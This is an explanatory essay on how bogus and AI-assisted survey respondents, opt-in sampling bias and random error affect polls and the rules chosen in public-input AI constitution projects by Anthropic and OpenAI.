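Opt-in panels generally let anyone sign up, and a determined person can open several accounts. In Pew Research Center's Q&A, Kennedy imagines someone earning $30,000 a month from five accounts run by AI, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece. A member of Pew's own panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, so using AI to answer them would earn about $22. The $30,000 figure is hypothetical, and a vendor might well notice an account that finishes 200 surveys a day, but the incentive to use AI is clearly greater on opt-in panels.

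Random recruitment also keeps most fraudsters out, because nobody can arrange to be invited. People who get a letter may still answer carelessly, but each can spoil only one set of answers. When Pew compared six samples in 2021, 8% of the opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, while only 1% to 2% did on the randomly recruited panels. Many of the questions were about uncommon things, so hardly anyone could truthfully have said "yes" that often.

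Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, suggests that bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic to qualify for more surveys, which is much the same reason YouGov gave in Britain. They may also make these claims unintentionally. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, so anyone who answers "yes" to everything is counted as Hispanic. Carelessness may also explain some of the false ages. Pew's menu for year of birth started at 2006, so a careless respondent who picked a year near the top would have been recorded as very young.

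A modest number of bogus respondents can therefore make up a large part of a small group. Suppose a sample of 1,000 includes 150 genuine Hispanic respondents and 100 bogus respondents, 50 of whom claim to be Hispanic. Then 25% of the respondents recorded as Hispanic are bogus, compared with about 6% of everyone else.

In February 2022 Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans who do is close to zero, but 12% of respondents under 30 said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of the rest. Pew described this experiment when it reported its repeat of the Holocaust question. The submarine result is in some ways more useful than the Holocaust one, because ambiguous wording or a real change in young people's opinions can't explain it.

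### Three ways to screen respondents

In its most recent study, Pew compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. In November 2024, just after the presidential election, it surveyed 11,114 adults from Lucid, a survey marketplace, through the company CloudResearch. Pew let everyone finish the survey, then worked out whom each method would have removed.

Trap questions ask about things that are almost certainly untrue of everyone. Pew's survey had four, and 18% of respondents said "yes" to at least one. The questions asked whether people used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist (6% said "yes"), had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920 (9%), had visited the International Space Station (10%), or had served on a rare type of icebreaker (8%).

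Before the survey begins, CloudResearch's automated system screens people with a few questions designed to catch yea-saying and inattention. It also checks that a written answer fits the question and looks for signs that people are disguising their device or location. Nearly half of the respondents (5,369 people) failed at least one check, and 70% of those who failed had given a faulty written answer.

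The third method, which campaign pollsters often use, matches respondents to a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters. Pew asked people for their name and home address, and 49% agreed to give them. It found a matching record for 73% of those people, or only 36% of the whole sample.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
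| Respondents left | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| The same, Hispanic adults | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Nonsensical, irrelevant or apparently AI-written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
| Average effect of answer order, 13 questions | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
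| Presidential vote | Tie | Harris +3 | Harris +6 | Harris +7 |

Voter file matching made the sample worse mainly because honest people were reluctant to give their details, for privacy reasons. Among those who refused, only 3% said "yes" to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents evidently gave details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not their own. Matching also excludes honest people who aren't registered to vote.

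Trap questions look like the best method, but the fall in yea-saying from 7% to 1% exaggerates their success. All four traps were yes-or-no questions, so they were bound to catch people who say "yes" to everything. They are less good at catching people who answer at random or pick their lies with some care. Someone who says "yes" with probability q passes all four with probability

(1 − q)⁴

For someone who says "yes" half the time, that is about 6%, rising to 41% for someone who says it one time in five. The traps removed only about half of the problem in the written answers and the order effects, which are fairer tests. Prescreening did roughly as well but removed nearly three times as many people, so it probably rejected many honest ones. Mercer acknowledges that nobody can directly count the bogus respondents a method misses or the honest ones it removes.

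### Order effects

Inattentive people tend to choose answers near the top of a list. In a question about undocumented immigrants, 43% of respondents chose "They should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" when it was the first option, and 34% chose it when it was the second. The gap was 15 points among respondents under 30 and 17 points among Hispanic respondents, but only 2 points among people who had refused to give their name and address.

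The gap gives a rough idea of how many people were not reading. Suppose a share b of respondents always pick the first of two options, and a share t of everyone else sincerely favour the option in question. Its support is then

- b + (1 − b) × t when it comes first
- (1 − b) × t when it comes second

The difference is b, so about 9% of respondents would have picked the first option whatever it said, and sincere support would be 34 ÷ 91, or 37%. Averaging the two orders gives 38.5%, which is close. Showing the options in random order is an easy and fairly effective way to protect against this kind of carelessness. It doesn't help when bogus respondents prefer an answer for what it says, as they seem to have done when Pew asked about the election.

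### The bias that bogus respondents had hidden

Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, which was close to Trump's actual winning margin of about 1.5 points. Every screening method made the result less accurate. After prescreening, Harris led by 6 points.

Mercer concludes that the sample had too many genuine Harris supporters, and that bogus respondents mostly cancelled out this error by saying they had voted for Trump. People who gave faulty written answers favoured Trump by 29 points, and people who said "yes" to 10 or more questions favoured him by 30. The survey showed the candidates in random order, so these people were not just choosing the first name. In Pew's 2021 comparison, the people who said "yes" to nearly everything said they had voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points, so bogus respondents do not always lean Republican and may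 simply name whoever won.

The study weighted only for demographics and region, so adjusting for party might have removed some of the surplus of Harris supporters. Even so, the result shows that a poor sample can come close to a benchmark. A vendor could cite the tie as proof of a good sample, even though it came from two large errors in opposite directions. Those errors might add up on the next question. A proposed rule for chatbots has no winner for bogus respondents to name, so it is hard to guess which way they would lean, except that they would probably agree with the rule.

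### The dispute over AI agents

Pew ran its survey in 2024, and Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that fake respondents have become more sophisticated and harder to remove. Much of the recent worry is about AI. Sean Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* that an AI agent can pass the standard checks in online surveys.

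Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think this conclusion goes too far. They distinguish between a person who uses a chatbot for some answers, an agent that completes a survey when a person gives it the link, and an agent that takes part in a survey panel with no human involved. They think Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it has been given. To stay in a managed panel such as Prolific, it would also need a credible account history and would have to get past checks that compare devices and behaviour across many surveys. They also object that nobody else can test the result because Westwood did not release the code.

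Two of the reply's five authors have ties to Prolific, which has a stake in the answer. Andrew Gordon works for the company, and David Rothschild, who also worked on the Xbox study, used to advise the company. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

Their distinction is still sound, because passing a check once is much easier than operating undetected for months. But the reply contains no evidence that panels catch such agents, and it calls for research to test this. The demand for code is also awkward, since publishing the code could help people cheat. The defence applies best to companies that manage their own panels. A marketplace that draws on hundreds of suppliers, like the one Anthropic used in 2023, may know much less about each respondent's history.

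### How common AI-written answers are

It is easier to measure how often people paste answers from a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied or pasted text. They suspected a participant of using AI if the copying and pasting suggested it or the participant admitted it. This applied to 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

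With only 50 people in the sample, 4 cases could plausibly mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%, but chance can't explain a gap of 76 points between two platforms. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used AI, or tell people who had a chatbot write their answers from people who used one to tidy up their grammar. In two further versions of the survey on Prolific, they suspected one person in 50 when the survey was longer and nobody in 50 when they asked participants not to use AI, bringing the Prolific total to 5 suspected users out of 150.

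Other estimates fall between these extremes. Xu and Malkin cite one online survey in which 34% of participants said they had used AI. They also cite estimates of 33% to 46% for Mechanical Turk workers who had to summarise a text, and about 30% for written answers in crowdsourced surveys. In Pew's 2024 survey, only about 1% of answers to a question about politicians looked AI-written, but respondents could skip that question, and the coding would have missed subtler cases. The rate evidently depends heavily on the platform and on how much writing the task requires. None of these figures measures how many respondents are autonomous agents. Xu and Malkin found none, but such agents were not yet widely available, so their finding is weak evidence about surveys run now.

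Some traditional checks are poor at detecting AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for other participants, so removing people who finished too fast would not have caught them. But only 67% of them answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though chatbots can answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves without much attention. If so, a fluent written answer is weak evidence that the same person's votes are sincere.

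Detecting AI text is also getting harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing software readily spots simple uses of AI but does little better than guessing when an AI agent imitates a whole respondent. Such agents still left traces in their behaviour, and a method that combined several of these traces did noticeably better than the best existing detector. However, a fraudster who knew about any one trace could avoid leaving it.

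### Replacing respondents with AI models

Some companies now ask an AI model what people would say instead of surveying them. Pew tested this with "digital twins", models that answer as particular people would. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, which would be a serious fault in a project looking for consensus. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, reached a similar conclusion. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated respondents came within about 2 points of a real poll on Trump's approval rating but missed by as much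 as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, and most questions about chatbot rules are of that kind. The gap between simulated and real polls was smaller for elections, a more familiar subject. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* gives a root mean squared error of 8.3 points for simulated polls in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls.

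### Votes and interviews in the AI projects

Several of the AI projects' safeguards deal with what participants wrote. The Anthropic project required people to vote before they could add a statement, and both it and OpenAI's project removed unusable entries. But removing a nonsensical statement does not remove its author's votes, and none of these steps would stop a fluent answer written by a chatbot.

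Anthropic's project also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, which could have made matters worse. Honest people who knew nothing about it were turned away, while anyone who wanted the reward could claim to have read about it. Suppose 7% of applicants were bogus and all of them made that claim, while 58% of the genuine applicants qualified. The bogus share of those admitted would then be

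7 ÷ (7 + 0.58 × 93) = 11%

Agree-or-disagree voting is the easiest task to fake, because each vote takes a second and leaves no written answer to check. Yea-sayers, who agree with every statement, inflate support for all of them, including any that make it into a constitution, and they inflate it most for unpopular ones. If 7% of respondents are yea-sayers, a statement that 5% of the sincere voters support appears to have 12% support, while one that 80% support rises only to 81%.

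A free-text interview is harder to fake by hand. An answer like "Pizza" to a question about politics, which one respondent gave in Pew's survey, is easy to spot, and the chatbot in the democratic fine-tuning project asked follow-up questions about people's own lives. But participants can paste those questions into another chatbot. Xu and Malkin later found little sign of this on Prolific, where the project recruited, though the project's interviews required more writing than their survey did.

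AI-written answers are especially troublesome for a project that collects ideas, because they look like good contributions. In the drone survey, suspected AI answers on how operators should handle people's data covered a median of four themes, against one for other answers, but they resembled each other more closely. Only 11% included a request to delete the data, against 30% of other answers. An organiser who read them might conclude that several thoughtful people had independently reached the same view, when a chatbot had written the answers. If the project is about how chatbots should behave, the developer could train a model on another model's answers and attribute them to the public.

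Democratic fine-tuning was open to both problems, because participants also voted on whether one value was wiser than another. If 7% were yea-sayers, 47% support among everyone else would be enough for a majority, and a majority was enough to add an arrow to the moral graph. OpenAI's rankings avoid yea-saying, but a participant could still ask a chatbot which response is best.

Organisers could easily catch many people who agree with everything by including pairs of opposite statements, such as one saying that a chatbot should offer moral advice unasked and another saying that it should not. Someone who agrees with both probably isn't reading, and the organisers could count the votes with and without such people to see whether the results change. Asking participants not to use AI is also easy. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, though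 a difference that small could be chance.

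## Whether sampling errors change the rules a model is given

A 6-point error in a survey result matters to a rulebook only if it changes which rules go in, and that depends on how the organisers turn answers into rules. Anthropic's 2023 project is the easiest to check because Huang and colleagues published their formula, their cut-off and the anonymised votes.

### From votes to a score

The voting software first looked for people who voted alike. It placed each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, using a technique called principal components analysis, and then divided the map into clusters. It found two opinion groups. The organisers then used the groups to calculate each statement's group-aware consensus score:

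GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

Here s is the statement, g is an opinion group, and P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group would vote "agree". Π means multiplying P across all the groups, so with two groups the score is one group's P times the other's.

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates penalises statements that divide them. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.45, whereas 70% agreement in both gives 0.49. The penalty is fairly mild, since a statement that everybody in one group supports can reach the cut-off of 0.723 with support from only 73% of the other. A "pass" vote lowers the score as much as a "disagree" vote, because the formula counts only agreement. A statement that 80% of each group supported and nobody opposed would score 0.64 and fail.

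The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70, so the cut-off was just above the median.

### How a sampling error moves a statement across the line

A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement to pass, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. The median score of 0.70 corresponds to just under 84% agreement in each group. Just over one more percentage point of agreement in each group would have put the median statement in the constitution.

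Pew found that opt-in samples had an average error of about 6 points on factual questions. Suppose volunteers' support for a statement differed from the public's by that much. If 85% of the public supported the statement and the volunteers' support was 6 points lower, it would get 79% in each group and score 0.62, a clear failure. If their support was 6 points higher, it would get 91% and score 0.83, a comfortable pass.

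Random error is about as large. The project collected at most about 139 votes per statement on average, or roughly 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. At 85% agreement, a random sample of 70 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the margin for the score is about 0.10 either way.

The table illustrates the combined effect of the two kinds of error. It is not a result from the project, and it assumes 70 votes from each group and a fixed cut-off of 0.723. The last three columns give the approximate chance that the statement passes.

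| True agreement in both groups | True score | Unbiased sample | Volunteers 6 points less keen | Volunteers 6 points keener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | Over 99% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 97% | 37% | Over 99% |
| 85% | 0.72 | 50% | 4% | 99% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 6% | Under 1% | 63% |
| 70% | 0.49 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A 6-point sampling bias can change whether a statement is included if its true support is between about 79% and 91%. It would not remove near-unanimous statements or add any that 30% or more of each group declines to support. Most of the resulting mistakes are mild because they replace one popular rule with another. Including a rule that most people oppose would take a far larger error.

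Six points is also probably too high an estimate of the error for popular statements. If people in favour are 26% more likely to take part, the error is 5.8 points on an evenly split question. But a statement that 85% of the public supports gets 87.7% among the volunteers, an error of less than 3 points, because there are fewer opponents to miss. So random error may well have been a bigger problem than selection bias for statements near the cut-off.

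Organisers can reduce random error by collecting more votes on the statements closest to the cut-off, without recruiting more participants. If the last 500 people in the Anthropic project had cast their usual 34 votes each on the 50 closest statements, each statement would have gained 340 votes. The margin of error within a group would have fallen from about 8 points to about 5.

Organisers can also require more agreement. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that produced objectives for conversations about mental health with the support of at least 96% of the US public, give or take 2 points. Even if selection bias had inflated that figure by 6 points, support would still be 90%. But objectives with such wide support tend to be general, and Konya and colleagues left the detailed rules to mental health experts.

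### Errors that raise every score

Yea-sayers inflate the apparent support for a statement. If they make up 7% of each group, as in Pew's unscreened 2024 sample, a statement with a true score of 0.704 scores 0.723, and a view held by 3% of sincere participants appears to have 10% support.

However, 0.723 was just the score the organisers had reached when they had their 95 ideas, not a cut-off chosen in advance. Yea-sayers raise all the scores but hardly change their order. Without them, the cut-off would have fallen to about 0.70, and nearly the same statements would have made the list. The view with 3% support would have missed the list either way, since yea-sayers raise its score only from 0.001 to 0.01.

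The same reasoning applies when volunteers like every statement somewhat more than the public does. It fails when they like some statements more and others less.

One such case may be the organisers' seed statement that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, such as medical or legal advice. Anthropic's own constitution had separate principles on medical, legal and financial advice, but nothing similar appears among the 75 public principles. People who already ask chatbots about their health would have good reason to vote against such a rule. People who had never used a chatbot might well support it, but the project's screen kept many of them out. The appendix suggests that applicants had to have both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, which would exclude more people than requiring only one.

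### An opinion group that is missing

Leaving out a whole group can change the ranking more than any error of a few points. Suppose statement A has 90% support in both groups that took part, and statement B has 86%. A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.74, so both pass and A ranks higher. If we add a third group of people who are wary of AI, and they support B at 86% but A at only 50%, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.64, so B ranks higher.

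More votes from the first two groups would never reveal this, so excluding people unfamiliar with AI is more troubling than the usual flaws of an opt-in panel.

Participants did disagree. The organisers included two opposing seed statements, one saying the AI should put the common good before individual rights and the other saying the reverse. Both failed for lack of consensus across the groups. Statements that the AI should not learn the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, and that it should not give advice, failed because too few people agreed with them overall. (Klingefjord and colleagues cite the statement about advice as an example of agreement, but Huang and colleagues list it among the rejected statements.) The method removes most of what people disagree about, and the statements that remain are the least likely to depend on who voted.

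### Choices that no sample can correct

The organisers made several decisions that could change the constitution as much as a sampling error could. One was to supply 21 seed statements, at least nine of which survive in recognisable form among the 75 principles. These include five of the seven taken from Anthropic's own constitution, such as the principles against torture and against threatening or aggressive replies. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, since there were 275 statements and only the earliest voters were more likely to see the seeds. Participants had to vote for the seeds, but some of the agreement between the two constitutions still comes from material that Anthropic supplied.

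Moderation removed about 850 statements, far more than the vote did. Discarding duplicates and nonsense does little harm, but staff also had to judge which statements were irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand.

The organisers also chose the length of the list. They matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, partly because they thought training was more likely to work on a list of similar density, but they acknowledge that no "true" reference point existed. They could instead have kept every statement and given those with higher scores more influence during training. Sampling errors would then have mattered less, because a statement whose score slipped from 0.74 to 0.70 would have lost a little influence rather than being dropped from the list.

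Merging then reduced six statements about avoiding harm to three, ten about objectivity to four, and 13 about reliability and honesty to eight. If training uses each principle equally often, merging affects how much weight each subject gets. It can also change what a statement means. One participant wrote that AI "should only be used as a tool for good", which is a demand on the people who use it. That statement became part of a principle calling instead for the model's responses to be those "most oriented towards the good".

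Perhaps the strangest result came from rewording a public statement into a principle to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution began a tale about a woman alone in a house at night. People who want AI not to be scary are probably not thinking of ghost stories. A perfect random sample could have approved the same statement and led to the same refusal.

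### What the public constitution changed in the model

Sampling errors matter less if the model hardly responds to its constitution. Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public constitution with a standard model trained on Anthropic's list. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, so the comparison shows what happens when a developer replaces roughly half of the content. A few misplaced statements would be a smaller change.

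The public and standard models had nearly the same general ability. They answered 72.3% and 72.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 85.6% and 85.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 points and the public model 0 on the Elo scale, where a gap of that size means the higher-scoring model wins about 53% of comparisons. The paper's text and table label this score in opposite ways, so it is somewhat uncertain which model was rated more harmless.

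The public model showed less social bias on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. Its bias score was lower in all nine categories, which included age, religion and disability.

The researchers also measured whose political opinions the models' answers resembled. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberal Americans than conservative ones, and the new constitution didn't measurably change this. But the public model's answers were slightly less like those of every political group, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to answer more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. So a constitution written with public input made the model's answers a little less like the public's, which shows that the origin of a rule is a poor predictor of its effect. This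 isn't necessarily a failure, since people may want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

Individual conversations differed more. The public model explained that the moon landings were real, while the standard model replied that it had no view. When asked whether companies should be allowed to dump toxic waste into rivers, the public model answered that it could not recommend this because it would harm people and the environment, and the standard model refused to make recommendations. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to grow smarter with more data, apparently because of a principle about learning from mistakes. The standard model answered that it could not. The researchers designed these prompts to bring out differences, so the conversations are not typical.

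So a few wrongly chosen principles would probably not change the broad test scores, but they could change the answer to a particular kind of request. The experiment can't show how strongly each principle affects the model, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model follows it. More than a year after the project, *C3AI* (2025) noted that whether models trained on constitutions follow a given principle was still an open question. It also describes an earlier finding by Kundu and colleagues that a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, and that specific principles helped to steer finer details. If that holds here, many of the broad principles are partly interchangeable, and an error matters most when it adds or removes a specific one.

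Huang and colleagues also trained both models on the same human feedback on helpfulness, which came from other people, so the 1,002 participants influenced only part of how the public model behaves. They used the same harmful prompts to train both models, and suggest that prompts chosen to suit the public principles might have been better. Such prompts might have produced larger differences between the models.

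### OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 project gave its participants less direct influence. The company's staff decided which proposals went into the Model Spec, rather than letting a score or cut-off determine the choice.

Overall agreement with an AI model applying the Model Spec was about 80%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political and sexual content. OpenAI cautions that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training and not from the text of the Model Spec.

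Hitzig and colleagues report an average of 16.7 participants per question. That is too few for the answers to any single question to support a rule about what people want. Even a random sample of 17 would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. A typical question would have had five or six participants from the United States and, on average, fewer than one from each of the other 18 countries.

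OpenAI partly avoided this problem by looking for patterns across many questions. It tried two automated versions, one in which a model read large batches of conversations at once and one in which it read them one at a time, and they produced largely similar proposals. A researcher also drafted changes after reading the material as a whole, and noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Pooling the questions reduces random error, but it would keep any bias that affected all of them, such as the effect of requiring everyone to read English.

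One change OpenAI adopted concerned political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text, which appears in the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October, allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. Under the new text, ChatGPT may write a speech explaining why a named candidate is the best choice, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

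OpenAI rejected one larger change and deferred another. Many participants wanted the model to produce more political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions.

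OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, which make its existing principles easier to read, from changes to those principles. The political wording is close to a clarification, since the old rule already allowed general persuasion, whereas allowing tailored content would have reversed a principle. On this evidence, participants had most influence where they wanted roughly what the company already wanted.

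The later history of the erotica proposal is another example. The Model Spec of October 2025 still barred erotica outside scientific, artistic and similar contexts, but noted that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since 2024. That month Sam Altman announced such a mode for ChatGPT, planned for December. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in March that the company had postponed it indefinitely. Engineers had trouble filtering out illegal scenarios, advisers worried about emotional attachment, and some investors saw little profit in it. The system for estimating ages was wrong about 10% of the time. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date.

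None of this depended on whether support among participants was 5 points too high. A random sample of adults in the same countries might well have supported erotica less, particularly if it had included people who don't read English, but OpenAI would still have needed a reliable way to keep children from accessing it. Likewise, stronger public support for tailored political messages would not have removed the risk of manipulation. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* separately prohibits individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

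The company's veto therefore limits the damage from a biased sample, but only by also limiting participants' influence. That influence may grow, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

Sampling could matter sooner for the criteria that OpenAI published alongside the project, because developers can use them to score or train models without any such review. In one question, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list of criteria for a good answer includes affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A different group of 17 people, from a different mix of countries, could easily have left that out or asked for the reverse. The criteria for another question include a warning about the legal penalties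 for refusing to hire women, which most other samples would probably have included too.

### Whether the moral graph depends on who took part

Democratic fine-tuning's organisers claim that participants' judgments place the wisest values at the top of the moral graph, and 89% of participants thought the result was fair.

The satisfaction figure is fairly robust. If 7% of the participants had approved of everything, sincere approval would still have been 88%. A selection bias of 6 points would leave it above 80%. But the figure cannot include people who would never spend 15 minutes discussing their values with a chatbot, and they might object most.

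The shape of the graph is more sensitive to sampling error. The 500 participants each judged three stories, making about 1,500 judgments in all. The finished graph has 100 arrows, so each rests on at most about 15 judgments on average, and fewer if the stories also covered pairs that produced no arrow. For a random sample of 15 people and an even split, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points. An arrow that needed only a bare majority could easily have been missing or reversed with another 15 people from the same platform.

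One such change can alter which value ranks first. Suppose again that participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, which puts D first under PageRank. If a different set of people had judged A wiser than D, the scores of B, A and D would have been in the ratio 1 to 2.70 to 1, putting A first. PageRank passes support along the arrows, so it passes errors along them too. A real graph has more arrows, which reduces the effect, but with 100 arrows among 85 values, many values can have only one or two.

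There is also reason to expect agreement whoever takes part, because Klingefjord and colleagues define values to exclude ideological commitments such as being "pro-life". In their table of examples, a supporter of abortion rights might want the model to help a girl make her own choice, and an opponent might want it to help her find people with more life experience. A model can do both. The definition removes much of the conflict before anyone votes, so people can agree on these values and still disagree about abortion.

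GPT-4's stories could also push very different samples in the same direction, because everyone would read the same persuasive text. The graph would then be stable because of the stories rather than the participants' values. Repeating the votes with stories by human writers would help to show whether the model had caused the convergence.

### What happens when the participants change

The CoVal follow-up included both returning participants and newcomers. Criteria from one group of volunteers evidently predicted another group's choices about as well as they predicted the first group's own choices.

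This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. All the responses to a question were versions of the one that the original participants had liked most, so they differed less than the responses in the first study. The criteria predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance when they gave two responses similar scores, and did better when the scores were further apart. Responses that took opposite sides on abortion or religion might have divided the two groups more. Both groups had also volunteered, so the comparison could not reveal a bias they shared.

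People within the sample also disagreed with one another. The criteria matched the participants' combined ranking noticeably more often than they matched individual choices. Averaging removes much of this disagreement, which makes a rule look more widely accepted than it is. A developer who used a random sample instead would still face the same disagreement.

Because the votes are public, researchers can test part of the Anthropic result without recruiting new participants. They could draw 1,002 participants from the data at random, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and then recalculate the opinion groups, the scores and the list of principles. They could repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each principle made the list. A principle that appeared in 990 lists would be safe from random error, while one that appeared in 550 would have made the original list largely by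 chance.

Testing the effect of selection bias requires new data. The most direct test would give the same instructions to one random sample and two volunteer samples, then train a model on each group's rules. The second volunteer sample is needed because two groups of volunteers would produce somewhat different rules by chance. If the model from the random sample differed from the two volunteer models no more than they differed from each other, the cheaper volunteer sample would have been good enough for that purpose.
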